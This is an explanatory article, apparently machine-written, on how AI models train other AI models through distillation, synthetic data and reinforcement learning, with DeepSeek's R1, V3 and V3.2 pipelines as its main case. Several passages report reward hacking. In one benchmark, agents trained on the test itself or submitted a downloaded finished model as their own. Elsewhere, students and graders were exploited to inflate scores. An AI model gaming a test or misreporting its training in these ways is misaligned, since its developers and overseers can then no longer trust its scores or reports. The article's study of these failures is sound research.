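# AI systems that train other AI systems: the risks of unverified training and the case of DeepSeek

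## What does it mean for one AI system to train another?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it by feeding it examples, scoring its attempts and adjusting it until it does roughly what they want. People once wrote most of the examples and did most of the scoring, but increasingly another model does this work. The model that supplies the examples, scores or probabilities is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

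Using one AI system to train another saves a lot of time and money, but a teacher model can pass its mistakes to a student model when nobody is checking. It can also pass on hidden traits or weaknesses in its safeguards, which are the trained refusals and external filters meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a useful case because it has published its methods for training new models with its earlier ones. According to disputed reports, it also trained on the output of American models.

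### From base model to assistant

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of its network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

Training comes in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but only continues text, so it makes a poor assistant. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, gave written instructions to GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI, it mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive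 text and did not stop where it should have.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs a question with an example answer and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that answer, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead. Each answer is scored by a person, a program with an answer key, or another model, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

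### Four jobs for a teacher

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares ways of teaching a small model. In one example, a student answers the question "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" by writing "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is 21". The correct answer is 11, because multiplication comes before addition. A teacher model can respond to this mistake in four different ways.

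The teacher model can write an example for the student, such as "2 × 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 is 11". Supervised fine-tuning then makes the student more likely to write that text. The push is strongest at the tokens the student was least likely to produce, here probably the opening "2". Training data written by a model is called synthetic data. Training on it is one form of distillation, which means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or its probabilities for each next word. If the teacher writes out its working step by step before the final answer, that working is called a reasoning trace, and the student learns to imitate it too. To check this kind of teaching, a person has to read the text and do the sum. This is easy for one line but a serious job for fifty thousand, and checking a proof or a medical answer takes an expert.

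The teacher can instead grade what the student wrote. The student then receives a single number, such as 0 for "21", and reinforcement learning makes that whole attempt less likely. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, the number doesn't show whether the student got the order of operations wrong or multiplied badly. A grader that looks only at final answers would also give full marks to an attempt that reached 11 through two mistakes that cancelled out. A short program can mark sums, and a human can check the answer key. Many requests to an assistant have no answer key, so developers use an AI grader, a model whose judgement of another model's answers serves as a training score or a filter. To check an AI grader, a person would have to read its instructions, independently mark a sample of the same answers and see how often the two agree.

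A teacher model can give much more detailed feedback by supplying its probabilities. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a student can learn from these probabilities as well as from words. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, gives the scores for the wrong sum. The teacher assigned a probability of only 5% to the "2" after the plus sign, where the student first went wrong, but 99% to the later "7" and 99% to the final "21". The wrong answer is not penalized because almost nothing else could follow "7 × 3 is".

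A person inspecting this lesson would see a column of percentages, each recording how likely the teacher was to write that token at that point, not whether anything is true. The inspector would have to run the same teacher on the same text to confirm the percentages, and would still have to do the sum to judge whether they favor the right answer. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, warn that even a capable teacher can mislead a student once the student has gone wrong.

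The fourth job is to run the whole training as an agent, a model with software that lets it execute commands, search the web and keep working over many steps. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target test, one high-end chip and ten hours, with no starter code and no data. One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems. An agent working on it chooses the data, the method and when to stop, without having to look at any particular problem. Depending on those choices, the student learns from downloaded examples, examples from a third model, grades, or a mixture.

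Checking this means going through the agent's scripts, data sources and log, which can be long. In one run that Rank and colleagues publish, Claude Opus 4.5 spent 104 turns and over nine hours training a small Google model to write code. It first tried training on about 203,000 examples but hit a time limit. It then cut the set to 20,000, found a missing file, trained again on 30,000 and raised the score from 0 to 37%. It also wrote a filter to keep test questions out of the training data. In other runs, agents trained on the test itself or downloaded a finished assistant model instead of training their own. Both are reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Rank and colleagues relied on another AI model to detect this cheating.

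Agents have become fairly good at this job. In the March 2026 study, the best agent, GPT-5.2, raised the average GSM8K score of four base models from 20% to 56%, compared with 87% for the versions post-trained by their original developers. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised one of those base models from 21% to 75%, compared with 82% for its official version, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026). Researchers have also begun to train models to train other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of practice tasks for this purpose.

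### How the practice spread

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and credited an earlier version to Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The aim was to transfer what a large, slow model had learned to a small, fast one, partly by using the probabilities the large model gives to wrong answers. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A small model that copies those relative probabilities learns something about how the large one generalises. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the large network's probabilities, compared with 67 for the large network itself. The same team controlled both networks and knew the right answer for every image.

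With language models, neither of those things could be taken for granted. Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 extend the list, showing it eight sample instructions at a time, until they had 52,445 instructions. They then trained GPT-3 on the result. A few months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 examples for less than $500, and trained a small Meta model on them for less than $100. Models also took over part of the grading. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, had a model criticise and revise its own answers under about ten written principles. A model then chose the better of two answers under such principles, and its choices trained the scorer for reinforcement learning. People still labelled answers for helpfulness, but not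 for harm.

Such methods are now routine. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), covers distillation and model-written training data as standard material. OpenAI reports a 46% success rate for its agents on research tasks of two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

### Unverified training

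Bai and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of their own approach, which is that using AI to supervise AI further automates decisions and quite possibly obscures them. Unverified training is training in which nobody has checked the teacher's data, grades or procedure against anything outside the teacher. An outside check could be an answer key, a calculator, a human reader, or a test that the teacher had no part in. The teacher's own confidence doesn't count, and neither does a close match between student and teacher. Thinking Machines Lab describes its token-by-token score as "unhackable", but only in the sense that a good score means desirable behaviour "from the teacher model's point of view". If the teacher wrongly adds before it multiplies, a student can match it perfectly and make the same mistake every time.

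In practice, developers check training to different degrees. Wang and colleagues automatically filtered their synthetic data for length, repetition and similarity, but these filters don't test whether an answer is right. One of the researchers then reviewed 200 examples by hand and found that the instruction made sense in 92%, the output was correct in 58%, and every part was sound in 54%. Bai and colleagues instead checked the grading, by testing models on 438 comparisons with known preferred answers to see whether the models' choices were good enough to train on.

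Training on faulty data can still improve a model. Those examples, nearly half of them defective, raised GPT-3's score on a test of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model trained on private user data and human annotations scored 40.8. Unverified training often works rather well, but it leaves the developer with a good score and little idea of what else the student learned.

Three separate things can go unchecked: where the data came from, what happened during the training, and what the finished model is like.

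The provenance of training data is the record of where it came from. The line "2 × 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 is 11" looks the same whether it was written by a schoolteacher, an earlier version of the student, or a rival company's model. Taori and colleagues named their source and noted that OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. Many developers disclose much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent. Even a record that names the teacher leaves open where the teacher's own training data came from.

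The training procedure has to be checked separately, because a developer can know the source of every example and still be wrong about what the training did. A student model may answer an arithmetic question correctly because it learned the order of operations or because that question was in its training set. An agent that submits someone else's finished model instead of training one will get an excellent score. A developer can't distinguish these cases by the score alone, so someone has to read the log.

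That leaves the character of the resulting model, meaning how it behaves, including on requests that nobody thought to try. Alpaca's makers published both its data and its recipe, but their evaluation of its behavior was preliminary. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca beat its teacher 90 times and lost 89. They also found that it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania, and said they had not designed adequate safety measures. Conversely, anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for months without learning who wrote its training data.

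An inspector who reads every training example can still be wrong about what the student has learned. In one of their digit experiments, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the examples used to train a small network on a large network's outputs. After they corrected a single setting that made the small network too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

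## Why does training on another model's output save time and money?

Training a model takes people to write and grade examples, chips to run the training, and research to find out which methods work. A teacher model can reduce all of these costs. The cost of human labor fell first. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that synthetic data made experiments cheaper and much faster, though it only worked for post-training once models reached about the level of GPT-4. How much computation is saved depends on how much the student model learns from each piece of text, which varies with the kind of distillation.

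### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "She stirred some sugar into her", and the only possible words are "tea", "coffee" and "gravel". The teacher gives them probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2%. The untrained student gives each word a probability of one third.

A model gives each word a logit, a raw number that it converts into a probability. Training moves each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current one. If the target is the single right answer "tea", the logit for "tea" moves by +0.67 and the others by −0.33 each, so training treats "coffee" and "gravel" as equally wrong. If the target is the teacher's full set of probabilities, the moves are +0.27 for "tea", +0.05 for "coffee" and −0.31 for "gravel". The student learns from this one example that coffee is a sensible answer and gravel isn't. A student that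 saw only single words, drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, would need roughly 360 of them to estimate coffee's share to within five percentage points.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

loss = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for a word, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

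Real teachers are often much more certain than this one. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. Numbers that small barely affect the loss. The remedy was to soften the probabilities with a temperature, T:

q(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

Here z(w) is the word's logit and the sum runs over all words v. T is normally 1. At T = 2, the teacher's 60%, 38% and 2% become 51%, 40% and 9%. At T = 20, which the team used for its digits, odds of a million to one shrink to two to one. The student trains at the same high temperature and returns to T = 1 afterwards. Softening also shrinks the training signal from the teacher's probabilities by a factor of about T², so the team multiplied that signal by T² when it also trained the student on the correct labels.

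### Training on written answers

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internal numbers and a vocabulary that both models share. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers requires only the text. Its loss is

loss = −Σ log p(next token | question and answer so far)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the teacher's answer. Each token is a single right answer, like "tea" in the example, so it carries less information than a full set of probabilities. But one long answer contains thousands of tokens, and over many answers the teacher's choices average out to its probabilities. The teacher writes each answer once, and the developer can then use it to train any number of students. A developer can also do this with a rival's model, as long as that model answers questions.

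The weakness of this method is that the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and is likely to make more mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from research on imitation, in which a small error rate ε can lead to a total error of as much as ε × T² over T steps (T here is not temperature). Doubling the length of an answer could therefore quadruple the total error.

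### Correcting the student's own text

On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student writes the text. Thinking Machines Lab scores it with the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

reverse KL = average of [log p(token) − log q(token)] over text the student writes

When the student worked out 5 + 2 × 3 as 21, the teacher gave a probability of only 5% to the "2" where the student went wrong. If the student gave that token 90%, the penalty there is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. If both models gave 99% to the final "21", the penalty there is zero.

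The measure isn't symmetric, so the direction matters. Matching a teacher's full probabilities, as in the sugar example, minimises the forward version, which averages over the teacher's choices instead of the student's. A student that always wrote "tea" would get a mild reverse penalty of log(1/0.6), about 0.5, but an infinite forward penalty for giving coffee no probability. The reverse version therefore lets a small model concentrate on one good way of answering instead of spreading its probability over all of them.

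The teacher's part takes little compute because it can score a whole answer in a single pass, whereas writing an answer takes a pass for every token. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an average training step took 868 seconds with one model scoring the student's text and 1,043 seconds with three. Most of the time went to generating the student's text, which reinforcement learning also requires. On-policy distillation therefore saves little on each step, and its advantage comes from needing far fewer steps.

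### One score for a long answer

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows why reinforcement learning needs so many steps. To train R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer at first and 65,536 later. A program checked the final answers, and each answer then received an advantage, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages it:

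advantage = (score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose that four of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing despite a great deal of computation. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers.

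Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, while on-policy distillation gives a number for every token. To test how much this matters, Thinking Machines Lab used a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The lab trained the model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps and, by the lab's estimate, with 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because distillation also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches. The lab sells a training service, so it has an interest in the result, but it has published the code.

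### Two comparisons with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other, distilled version had only supervised fine-tuning, on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek generated with R1. The distilled version scored higher on all four reported tests. The gap was widest on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and narrowest on an easier set of mathematics problems, where the distilled version scored 94.3% and the other 91.6%. DeepSeek called distillation "economical" but gave no computing times for the comparison, so the results are stronger evidence about quality than about cost.

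In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured computing time in GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). They took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher models' written answers and trained it further with either on-policy distillation or reinforcement learning, using only mathematics and programming questions. On-policy distillation gave better scores and used a tenth of the GPU hours.

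| Student | Further training | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | not given |
| Qwen 32B | Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% | not given |
| Qwen3 8B | None (starting point) | 55.0% | 55.6% | not given |
| Qwen3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Qwen3 8B | On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

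This test is better controlled than DeepSeek's because both versions started from the same model. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is a poor method in general, since that model was itself produced by distillation and a much stronger teacher was available.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation half of the experiment with its own set-up. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 teacher-written answers, after which the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, the lab estimates that reaching 70% with more written answers would have taken about two million of them and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

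In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student for just 100 rounds. Its average score on the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to its teacher's 39.3%.

### Saving computation and saving research

These figures exclude the cost of making the teacher. DeepSeek had already trained R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and Alibaba had already put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the 70 steps of reinforcement learning produced the teacher, so making the distilled copy cost more in total than reinforcement learning alone. Distillation reduces the total cost only if the teacher already exists or can train several students, as when Alibaba used its large models to train six smaller ones.

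GPU hours don't capture the saving in research, which is harder to measure. Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on search, trying small variations of a strategy until one works better. A student model can learn the final strategy without going through the earlier ones. It can also benefit from the method the original researchers found without repeating their search for it.

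*DeepSeek-R1* describes several unsuccessful attempts. Reinforcement learning failed to improve two of DeepSeek's smaller models on AIME because their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate, though it did work on another small model that specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek also tried a grader that marked each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the grader led to reward hacking. A third attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and had worked in the Go program AlphaGo. This proved difficult because text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game.

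A developer that fine-tunes a model on R1's finished answers doesn't have to repeat any of these experiments, or even know about them. DeepSeek published its failures, but even when a company keeps its methods secret, others can get some of the benefit by training on its model's answers. This matters most when the model belongs to a competitor, because a company that trains on its own earlier model has already paid for the failed experiments. The dispute over whether DeepSeek trained on American models is partly about this saving.

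### Can a student pass its teacher?

In both the DeepSeek and the Qwen comparison, the student scored lower than its teacher. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for its 32-billion-parameter student. Qwen3-32B, the smaller of Alibaba's two teachers, scored 81.4%, against 74.4% for the 8-billion-parameter student. This fits the formulas, because each loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training does not reward a student for being better than its teacher.

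Students sometimes score slightly higher than their teachers on particular tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in experiments for *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* that students reached between 96% and 103% of their teachers' average scores on problems like those in their training.

It is less clear whether on-policy distillation gives a student new abilities or just makes it more reliable. Yang and colleagues measured the share of AIME 2024 questions that their 8-billion-parameter model could solve at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left the share at 90.0%, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. They concluded that distillation had increased the model's reasoning potential, but the gain was one question out of 30, and the gain on the 2025 exam was also one question.

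Cui and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly, taking 256 answers from each model to every AIME question, and up to 1,024 from the untrained student where the trained one seemed to have solved something new. They also read the doubtful solutions by hand. The untrained student could solve 73 problems at least occasionally. The trained student solved 65, all of which the untrained student could also solve. The drop from 73 to 65 may mean little, because the untrained student had extra attempts. After training, the student solved many of these problems far more often.

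I think this is the better evidence, although it covers only one small student model and two teachers. Other researchers had made both teachers by training that same student with reinforcement learning.

The result also fits how the method works. A correction applies only to what the student writes, so the method does little to directly reinforce a good idea that the student almost never produces. Fine-tuning on written answers doesn't have this limit, because it trains the student on text it would not have written itself.

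Some researchers are trying to train students that outperform their teachers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before its reinforcement learning, and extrapolates from the difference. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* uses the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning to guide a model twice its size.

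### How on-policy distillation fails

The method that worked for Cui and colleagues' first student failed for another, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model paired with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy still rose, from 0.2% to 5.4%, and its training loss fell as smoothly as in the successful run, so a developer watching only those two measures could have missed the problem.

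This happened because the teacher gave high scores to long, repetitive text that it would rarely write itself. As with the "21" in the wrong sum, more repetition is easy to predict once a passage has started to repeat. Cui and colleagues call the result reward hacking. Leaving answers that hit the length limit out of training raised average accuracy by about three percentage points, and fine-tuning the student on written answers first also helped.

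A student can also stop improving. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) found that the same students sometimes learned very little from larger teachers with higher test scores, and much more from teachers of their own size that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The larger teachers' strongest corrections fell more often on technical details such as digits, while the more successful teachers' fell on the openings of sentences and on decisions about how to proceed. Corrections at different tokens can also cancel each other out when training combines them. Choosing the strongest available teacher is therefore not always the best use of money.

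### Unfamiliar problems

A distilled model can nearly match its teacher on one exam but fall well behind on a newer one. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 70.0% on the 2025 exam, which appeared after its training. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it fell from 72.6% to 49.6%, according to Yang and colleagues. The score of Alibaba's distilled 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 76.0% to 67.3%, but Alibaba released that model after the 2025 exam, so the result is a weaker test of how it handles new questions.

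In a controlled experiment, Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a tiny model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then made a teacher from it by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. A student that started from the same tiny model gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations. It gained only 76% to 86% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on.

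With full-sized models, the student could end up worse than it started. When Qwen3-32B taught Qwen3-8B from fairly narrow sets of mathematics problems, the student reached 99.3% of its teacher's score on familiar tests. On harder competition problems, it fell 3.7% below its starting score, even though the teacher was better at most of them. Students that learned from specialist teachers lost more, about 11%, but those teachers had lost even more in their own training. The result for specialist teachers needs some caution because the researchers sorted the tests into familiar and unfamiliar partly by where those teachers had got worse.

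Combining skills was even harder. Students that learned separately from different teachers, such as one for programming and one for long documents, improved at both skills, but they scored 18% to 24% below the best teachers on tasks that required several skills at once. When the researchers used both a better teacher and a broader set of training problems, the student's mathematics score no longer fell below its starting level.

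## How did DeepSeek use its own models to train their successors?

In its technical reports, DeepSeek describes using older models to write, edit and grade the training data of newer ones. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024, but it also trained the finished V3 on reasoning written by an early, internal version of R1. A year later it trained V3.2 on the output of specialist models, and in 2026 it trained V4 by on-policy distillation. Over these releases, DeepSeek's models took over more of the checking.

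### R1-Zero and its answer keys

R1-Zero is the simplest case, because no other model wrote its examples or graded its answers. DeepSeek made it by training V3-Base with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company skipped that step because solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may never find better ways to reason.

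The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and each had an answer that a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final number or expression with a reference answer. For code, it ran the model's solution on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also avoided AI graders for these subjects because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

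R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often as at the start. But the programs checked only the final answer and the layout, not the reasoning in between. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

### Group relative policy optimization

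DeepSeek's name for scoring each answer against others to the same question is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Training tries to increase this quantity:

J = average over the group of [ min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D ]

A is an answer's advantage, calculated as before from the group's scores. r is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps r within a set range, and D is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

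Suppose a model writes four answers to "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" R1-Zero's training gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the right format, which meant putting the reasoning between two markers. If each is worth one point, the scores might be:

| Answer | Correct | Format | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, with markers | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 21, with markers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 21, with markers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
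| 21, without markers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The average score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Two of the wrong answers score exactly the average, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. GRPO penalizes an answer only if it scores below its group's average.

Before any update, r is 1 for every answer and J is zero. Suppose an update makes the first answer 1.5 times as likely and the last answer half as likely, and does not change the other two. Ignoring the penalty, J is now (1.5 × 1.41 − 0.5 × 1.41) / 4, or about 0.35, so the update was an improvement.

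DeepSeek needed the ratio because it generated 8,192 answers at a time and trained on them in 16 batches. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it generated the answers. Clipping limits how much a good answer can count once it has become much more likely. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose setting that let a good answer become 11 times as likely before the limit applied.

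The penalty was also weak. Its formula is

D = (reference probability / new probability) − log(reference probability / new probability) − 1

If the reference is the model that wrote the four answers, D averages about 0.09. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty lowers J by only about 0.0001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model become very different from the one it started as.

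An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an unfinished answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is probably its efficiency.

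DeepSeek later stopped dividing by the standard deviation, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. The advantages in the table would then be +1, 0, 0 and −1. The change matters more for hard questions, where it reduces the weight given to a rare correct answer. If only one of 16 answers is right and a right answer scores 1, its advantage falls from about 3.9 to 0.94.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first needed readable examples to make a model that people could comfortably use. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and programs removed any with wrong final answers, repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote the reasoning in some of the remaining solutions in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also used V3 to tidy the text and translate the reasoning into the language of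 the question.

R1 writes its reasoning in the first person partly because of this editing. DeepSeek warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the company's design choices rather than humanlike intelligence.

Programming problems required more work because the contest websites don't publish their test cases. DeepSeek had an older model, V2.5, write programs that generated tests for 7,655 problems. It then checked the tests against existing solutions, discarding any test that known correct solutions failed and selecting tests that caught known wrong ones.

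DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the readable examples, then trained the result with reinforcement learning. It added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance in a test on a smaller model.

The resulting model then wrote most of a much larger set of 804,745 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek generated several answers and kept only the correct ones. Where a simple rule couldn't determine whether an answer was correct, V3 judged it against a reference answer. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took some of them from V3's training data and had V3 add reasoning to others, which human annotators checked.

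The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. One person reading full-time at an ordinary speed would need roughly a century to finish it, so programs and models had to do most of the checking. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these examples, so the model that wrote most of the reasoning influenced R1 only through its text.

| Stage | Source of the text | Checks | AIME 2024 afterwards |
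|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | The model itself | Answer keys, code tests, format rules | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning on readable examples | R1-Zero, edited by people and models | Answer keys, format rules, people | 59.0% |
| First round of reinforcement learning for R1 | The model itself | Answer keys, code tests, language rule | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Mainly the previous stage's model, plus V3 and reused data | Rules, V3, people | 78.1% |
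| Last round of reinforcement learning | The model itself | Rules, plus AI graders for general tasks | 79.8% |

The last round of training ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek still used answer keys and tests to score reasoning problems, but it needed AI graders for general requests. To train a helpfulness grader, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It trained a separate safety grader on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek used these graders only in the final 400 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

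This round improved the AIME score by less than two points, but R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. A version of GPT-4 grades Arena-Hard, and V3 had used Arena-Hard's judging instructions when it picked the winning answers for the helpfulness grader. Some of the gain may therefore come from R1 learning to write answers that AI graders score highly, which aren't necessarily the answers people prefer.

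R1 was more readable than R1-Zero and much better at following instructions, but it did worse on some tests. It scored 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.8% for R1-Zero, and 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero.

Nature published the work in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. By then, other researchers were trying to extend the methods beyond mathematics and coding, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025). DeepSeek considers this an open problem because nobody has a reliable way to score tasks such as writing.

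### How R1's reasoning went into V3

DeepSeek used an R1 model to help train V3, which it released a month before R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples and generated the reasoning examples with the help of "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". This model's answers were accurate but too long and poorly formatted, so DeepSeek didn't train V3 on them directly.

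DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each subject, such as mathematics or code. It trained each specialist on every problem twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with R1's answer and an instruction to reflect and verify. Reinforcement learning then taught the specialist to combine the two styles even without the instruction. DeepSeek generated many answers with the specialists and used the best ones to train V3.

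DeepSeek trained V2.5 with and without R1's reasoning to measure its effect. With it, the score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and on a programming test from 31.1% to 37.4%. The average mathematics answer also grew from 769 tokens to 1,510, which made the model more expensive to run.

V2.5 wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions in V3's fine-tuning data, and human annotators checked them. DeepSeek later reused part of that data for R1, so some of V2.5's answers may well be in R1's training data. Tracing R1's training data therefore means looking at R1-Zero, V3, V2.5, the internal R1 model and an unreleased model from the middle of R1's training.

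In V3's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rules to check answers wherever possible. A grader trained from V3 handled questions whose correct answers could be worded in many ways. For open-ended requests, V3 voted on its own answers, an approach DeepSeek took from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. DeepSeek tested V3's judgement on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers. V3's scores of 87.0% with a single verdict and 89.6% with a majority of six were about level with the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but even the majority verdict was wrong about one time in ten.

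### V3.2: specialists and generated tasks

DeepSeek made this use of specialists more systematic in V3.2. It trained separate models for mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, agentic coding, agentic search, writing and general questions. All of them started from the same base model and went through large-scale reinforcement learning. They then generated the training examples for the final model, which performed only slightly worse than the specialists. A further round of reinforcement learning on all the subjects together closed the gap.

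In that round, DeepSeek used rules to score reasoning and agent tasks, and an AI grader to score general requests, with a separate list of criteria for each request. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training. For comparison, the computing time it reported for R1 was about 5.5% of the time for V3's pre-training.

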